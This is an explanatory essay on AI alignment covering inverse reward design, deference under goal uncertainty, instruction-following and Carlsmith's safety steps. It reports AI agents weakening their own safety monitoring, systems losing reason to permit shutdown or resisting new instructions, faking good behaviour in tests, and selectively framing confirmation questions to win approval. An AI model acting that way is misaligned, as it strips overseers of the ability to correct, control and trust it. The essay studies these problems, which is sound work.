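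Higher levels also bring new risks. A detailed model of human psychology would help a system deceive people if something else went wrong with it. Users may also stop checking a system that is nearly always right. If a system's plans are wrong 10% of the time and an alert user catches 90% of the wrong ones, bad plans get through 1% of the time. If a better system is wrong only 2% of the time, but its user has grown careless and catches just 10% of the wrong plans, bad plans get through 1.8% of the time. Arbital suggests it may be safer to use a model of people's wishes only to flag problems in plans that another method produced.

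### Treating the stated goal as evidence

Many AI systems learn or plan with a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a score. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a system should treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what its designer wants, not as the definition of it. How much the system can infer from that evidence depends on the situations the designer had in mind.

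Their example is Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function gives no sensible score for it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight in. Their method works as follows:

1. Alice writes a reward function for a training map that contains only dirt, grass and a target.
2. The robot calculates how it would behave on that map if it followed her function.
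3. It considers many possible true goals. The better that behaviour would have been for a given goal, the more probable the goal becomes.
4. On a new map, it chooses a route that does reasonably well even under the least favourable of the goals that remain plausible.

The third step uses two formulas, here in simplified notation:

```
P(stated | true)  ∝  exp(β · V(stated, true))
P(true | stated)  ∝  P(true) · exp(β · V(stated, true)) / Z(true)
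```

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". V(stated, true) is the average score the true goal would give the robot's behaviour when it pursues the stated goal on the training map. The number β represents how good Alice is at writing reward functions. If β is 0, her choice is no better than random and gives no information about the true goal. The second formula uses Bayes' rule to reverse the first, starting from P(true), the probability of each goal before Alice wrote anything. Z(true) is the sum of exp(β · V) over all the goals she could have stated, so a candidate for the true goal doesn't become more probable just by giving them all high scores.

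A small example with invented numbers shows how the robot treats lava. The robot earns 10 points for reaching the target and loses some for each square it crosses. On the training map, it can cross three squares of dirt or three of grass. Alice can state either that dirt loses fewer points than grass or that grass loses fewer than dirt, and she chooses the first. Three true goals are possible and equally likely at first, and β is 1. On the new map, the short route crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, while the long route crosses six squares of dirt.

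| Possible true goal | Cost of dirt, grass and lava | Probability after Alice's choice | Score of short route | Score of long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 0 | 49% | 8 | 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 100 | 49% | −92 | 4 |
| C | 2, 1, 0 | 2% | 6 | −2 |

Alice's choice nearly rules out C, under which she would have preferred grass. Even if she never made a mistake, her choice couldn't separate A from B, because both goals score every route on the training map identically. A map with lava would be a distinguishing example, but she never saw one. A robot that took her literally would assume A and choose the short route. A cautious robot would choose the long route, because its worst case is −2 and the short route's is −92.

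Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. When the robot had a separate signal for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but in the test one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot tended to go to a target that both sensors registered as the target.

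The method also worked without a lava signal when Alice's reward function used raw sensor readings. It did much worse when her function scored labels from a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to work out both which scores for the raw readings would explain behaviour based on those labels and which of those scores it couldn't trust. A robot that took the function literally also did worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

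A cautious robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't mention will avoid lava, but it will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. A robot that compares worst cases also needs a reference point for scoring its actions. If one of two actions always scores zero, the robot will choose that action unless every plausible goal favours the other. Somebody therefore has to choose the safe default, which is another unstated detail. In these experiments, the best reference point was the robot's typical behaviour in training, probably because the new maps closely resembled the training maps.

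The method can also fail if the true goal isn't among the candidates, or if designers make systematic mistakes that the formula doesn't allow for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected progress to come mainly from asking the designer further questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer choose among sets of reward functions, and updates the probabilities after each choice. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with cautious planning. Like PICK, both narrow down the candidates through a person's answers, but they add a rule for how to act while several remain.

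### When the system has nothing left to learn

Uncertainty about the goal also gives a system a reason to let people overrule it. Stuart Russell, who helped develop inverse reward design, gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, Alice approves the booking only when its value is positive, which happens 60% of the time. The bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

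The advantage of asking disappears once the assistant knows the answer. If it has learned that the booking is worth 25 to Alice, asking and booking both yield 25, and asking does worse if she might refuse by mistake. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises this as an objection to relying on uncertainty for safety. A system unsure of its goal can do better by observing people until it has learned all it can, and after that it no longer has a reason to let them shut it down.

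That would be harmless if the system had learned the right goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates what could go wrong by describing an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour, so it has a reason to ask people. But no answer about colours would lead it to question the paperclips, because every goal it considers includes them.

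Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distinguished "do what we say" systems from "do what we mean" systems by what they optimize. The first kind optimizes a goal that somebody has written down, while the second optimizes a hidden variable that nobody has stated and the system must infer, as in inverse reward design. He later called this definition flawed, because a system can optimize something hidden without doing what anyone means, as a robot searching for buried treasure does. The distinction depends on how the hidden variable is related to the evidence the system receives from people.

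Shah didn't think a system should rely on inference alone, since the results can be arbitrarily bad if the true goal isn't among those it considers. He raised the idea of putting a "do what we say" layer around a "do what we mean" core. The core would handle ordinary requests, and the outer layer would shut the system down whenever people asked, even if the core was certain they were making a mistake.

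This means people have to specify only a single command explicitly, rather than a whole morality. The command still leaves details open, such as who may give it and whether the system may first finish a surgical operation. But people can discuss a few such questions in advance and write down the answers.

### Do what I mean and check

Seth Herd, who studies how to align AI built on language models, would have advanced AI follow instructions instead of pursuing its best estimate of human values. He calls the approach "do what I mean and check". The system interprets an instruction as a competent listener would and predicts the consequences of acting on it. It asks for confirmation if the consequences exceed a threshold the person has set, or if it finds conflicting interpretations. This resembles asking only when a wrong guess is likely or would be serious.

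Herd compares such a system to an ideal employee. If the boss asks for higher sales of one product, the employee understands, without being told, not to get them by taking customers away from the company's other product. But even if the employee is certain, perhaps rightly, that the boss would love a holiday, the employee won't cancel the boss's appointments without asking, because the boss wants to make that decision.

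Herd was less optimistic in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). A system whose only goal is to complete its latest instruction has a reason to resist the next one, because a new instruction might stop it from finishing. Herd's best remedy is a ranked list of priorities: shutting down when told to, then staying open to new instructions, and only then carrying out the current one. He concedes that this feels like a clumsy hack. Like Shah's outer layer, the list states the few most important commands explicitly and leaves the rest to interpretation.

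The developer also has to decide whose instructions count and what happens when two of those people disagree. Users can trick current models into obeying requests the models are supposed to refuse. One reader of Herd's essay objects that checking with the user does nothing to protect everyone else. The reader argues that a system has to weigh the consequences for other people to refuse harmful requests sensibly, which requires it to understand human values and apply them well. Herd partly agrees, and hopes that systems that follow instructions could help people solve that harder problem.

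### Instructions that rule out the worst

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that stating the right instructions is the main difficulty. He divides the task of making an advanced AI safe into four steps:

1. Get it to follow instructions in situations where a failure would not be catastrophic.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking its good behaviour there.
3. Make sure that it still follows instructions when it has a real opportunity to do catastrophic harm.
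4. Give it instructions that rule out such harm.

Carlsmith considers the fourth step the easiest. He assumes that the system interprets instructions with common sense, as a human assistant would. The worst behaviour, such as killing people, sabotaging research or evading human monitoring, is then easy to forbid, and doing so might take little more than an explicit instruction. He expects subtle forms of manipulation to be harder to define. If an AI does take over the world, he expects that it will have disobeyed its instructions. He also thinks that AI systems could search a set of instructions for contradictions and dangerous implications.

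This partly answers Yudkowsky's story. An assistant with common sense, told to get someone out of a building, would know that she should be alive afterwards. But Carlsmith's optimism is about flagrant misbehaviour, and it doesn't extend to details such as whether to save the dog, which an instruction not to kill anyone doesn't settle.

In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that an AI that follows instructions safely has more room for error than one that pursues a goal without limit. If a system pushes a goal to extremes over the long term, a small flaw in the goal may be disastrous. He would rather build systems that mostly have no such goals.

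Developers already ask for this kind of interpretation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its model Claude, says that Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.

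### Knowing what people mean and acting on it

Intelligence lets an AI work out what people mean, but its design and training determine what it pursues. Some people therefore argue that an AI clever enough to be dangerous might see that nobody wants the building to explode and blow it up anyway. Its developers can't simply tell it to adopt the right goal once it is clever enough to understand that goal, because they would first have to make it care about the instruction.

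In *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, Herd thinks that whether this reply holds depends on how AI develops. He accepts it for a system whose abilities could grow suddenly, because developers would have to set its goals before it understood much. But today's systems seem to improve more gradually, so developers can train a model until it understands language well, then use that understanding to set its goals before it becomes dangerous.

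Current AI systems sometimes recognize a requirement and then depart from it. Wang and Zhang's coding agent, for example, noticed that a design arguably broke a stated requirement but was still ready to build it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed two cases in October 2026 in which agents had considered whether to keep the company's safety monitoring intact, but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. The instructions left a limit unstated, and the agents filled it in wrongly without asking.

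More accurate inference wouldn't necessarily prevent such cases. A model could correctly state what a user wants in every test and still not act on that understanding. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously and regards his first three steps as extremely difficult. Developers can't give a system a real chance to seize power to see whether it declines, so they have to extrapolate from safer tests. A system trying to pass those tests would behave just like a trustworthy one.

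Without such deception, he thinks, the extrapolation may be manageable. He imagines training an AI never to press a button that would give it more computing power, without testing it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. If it leaves the button alone with fans of every other team, it will presumably do the same with Dolphins fans. A first real opportunity to take power may differ from earlier tests in ways that matter much more than which team someone supports.

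### Questions that people cannot judge

Herd's approach also relies on people to give useful answers when the system asks for confirmation. He admits that having the AI predict the outcome of a major request before acting would not be foolproof. A person who receives a plan for a new cancer treatment may be no better at judging it than someone who can't read Python is at judging a postcondition. Carlsmith raises a similar problem in evaluating advanced AI, and asks whether a huge team of average online workers could evaluate research in string theory. The capture-the-flag experiment suggests that people who lack the knowledge to judge a result may also approve it too readily.

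The experiments with examples suggest that it is better to ask people about specific consequences than to ask them to approve a whole plan. People need medical knowledge to answer "Do you approve this treatment plan?", but they only need to know what the patient wants to answer "The patient will probably lose her sense of smell. Is that acceptable?" Asking about consequences belongs to the third of Arbital's levels, at which the system reports results that people don't expect. But a long plan may have thousands of consequences, so the system has to choose which ones to mention.

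The system's choice of what to ask can go wrong in two ways. A system that overlooks the patient's sense of smell won't ask about it, just as PICK can't ask about a reading that none of its candidates contains. A system that seeks approval for a harmful plan can ask only about harmless consequences. Even an honest question might influence the person who answers it. Arbital describes a hypothetical, very advanced system that asks users to consider an argument that would change their minds whether or not it was valid.

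"Do what I mean and check" therefore protects people much better against a system that has misunderstood them than against one that is trying to mislead them. A second AI could choose which consequences to show people, but this would help only if it detected the consequences the first one missed and had no incentive to hide them.
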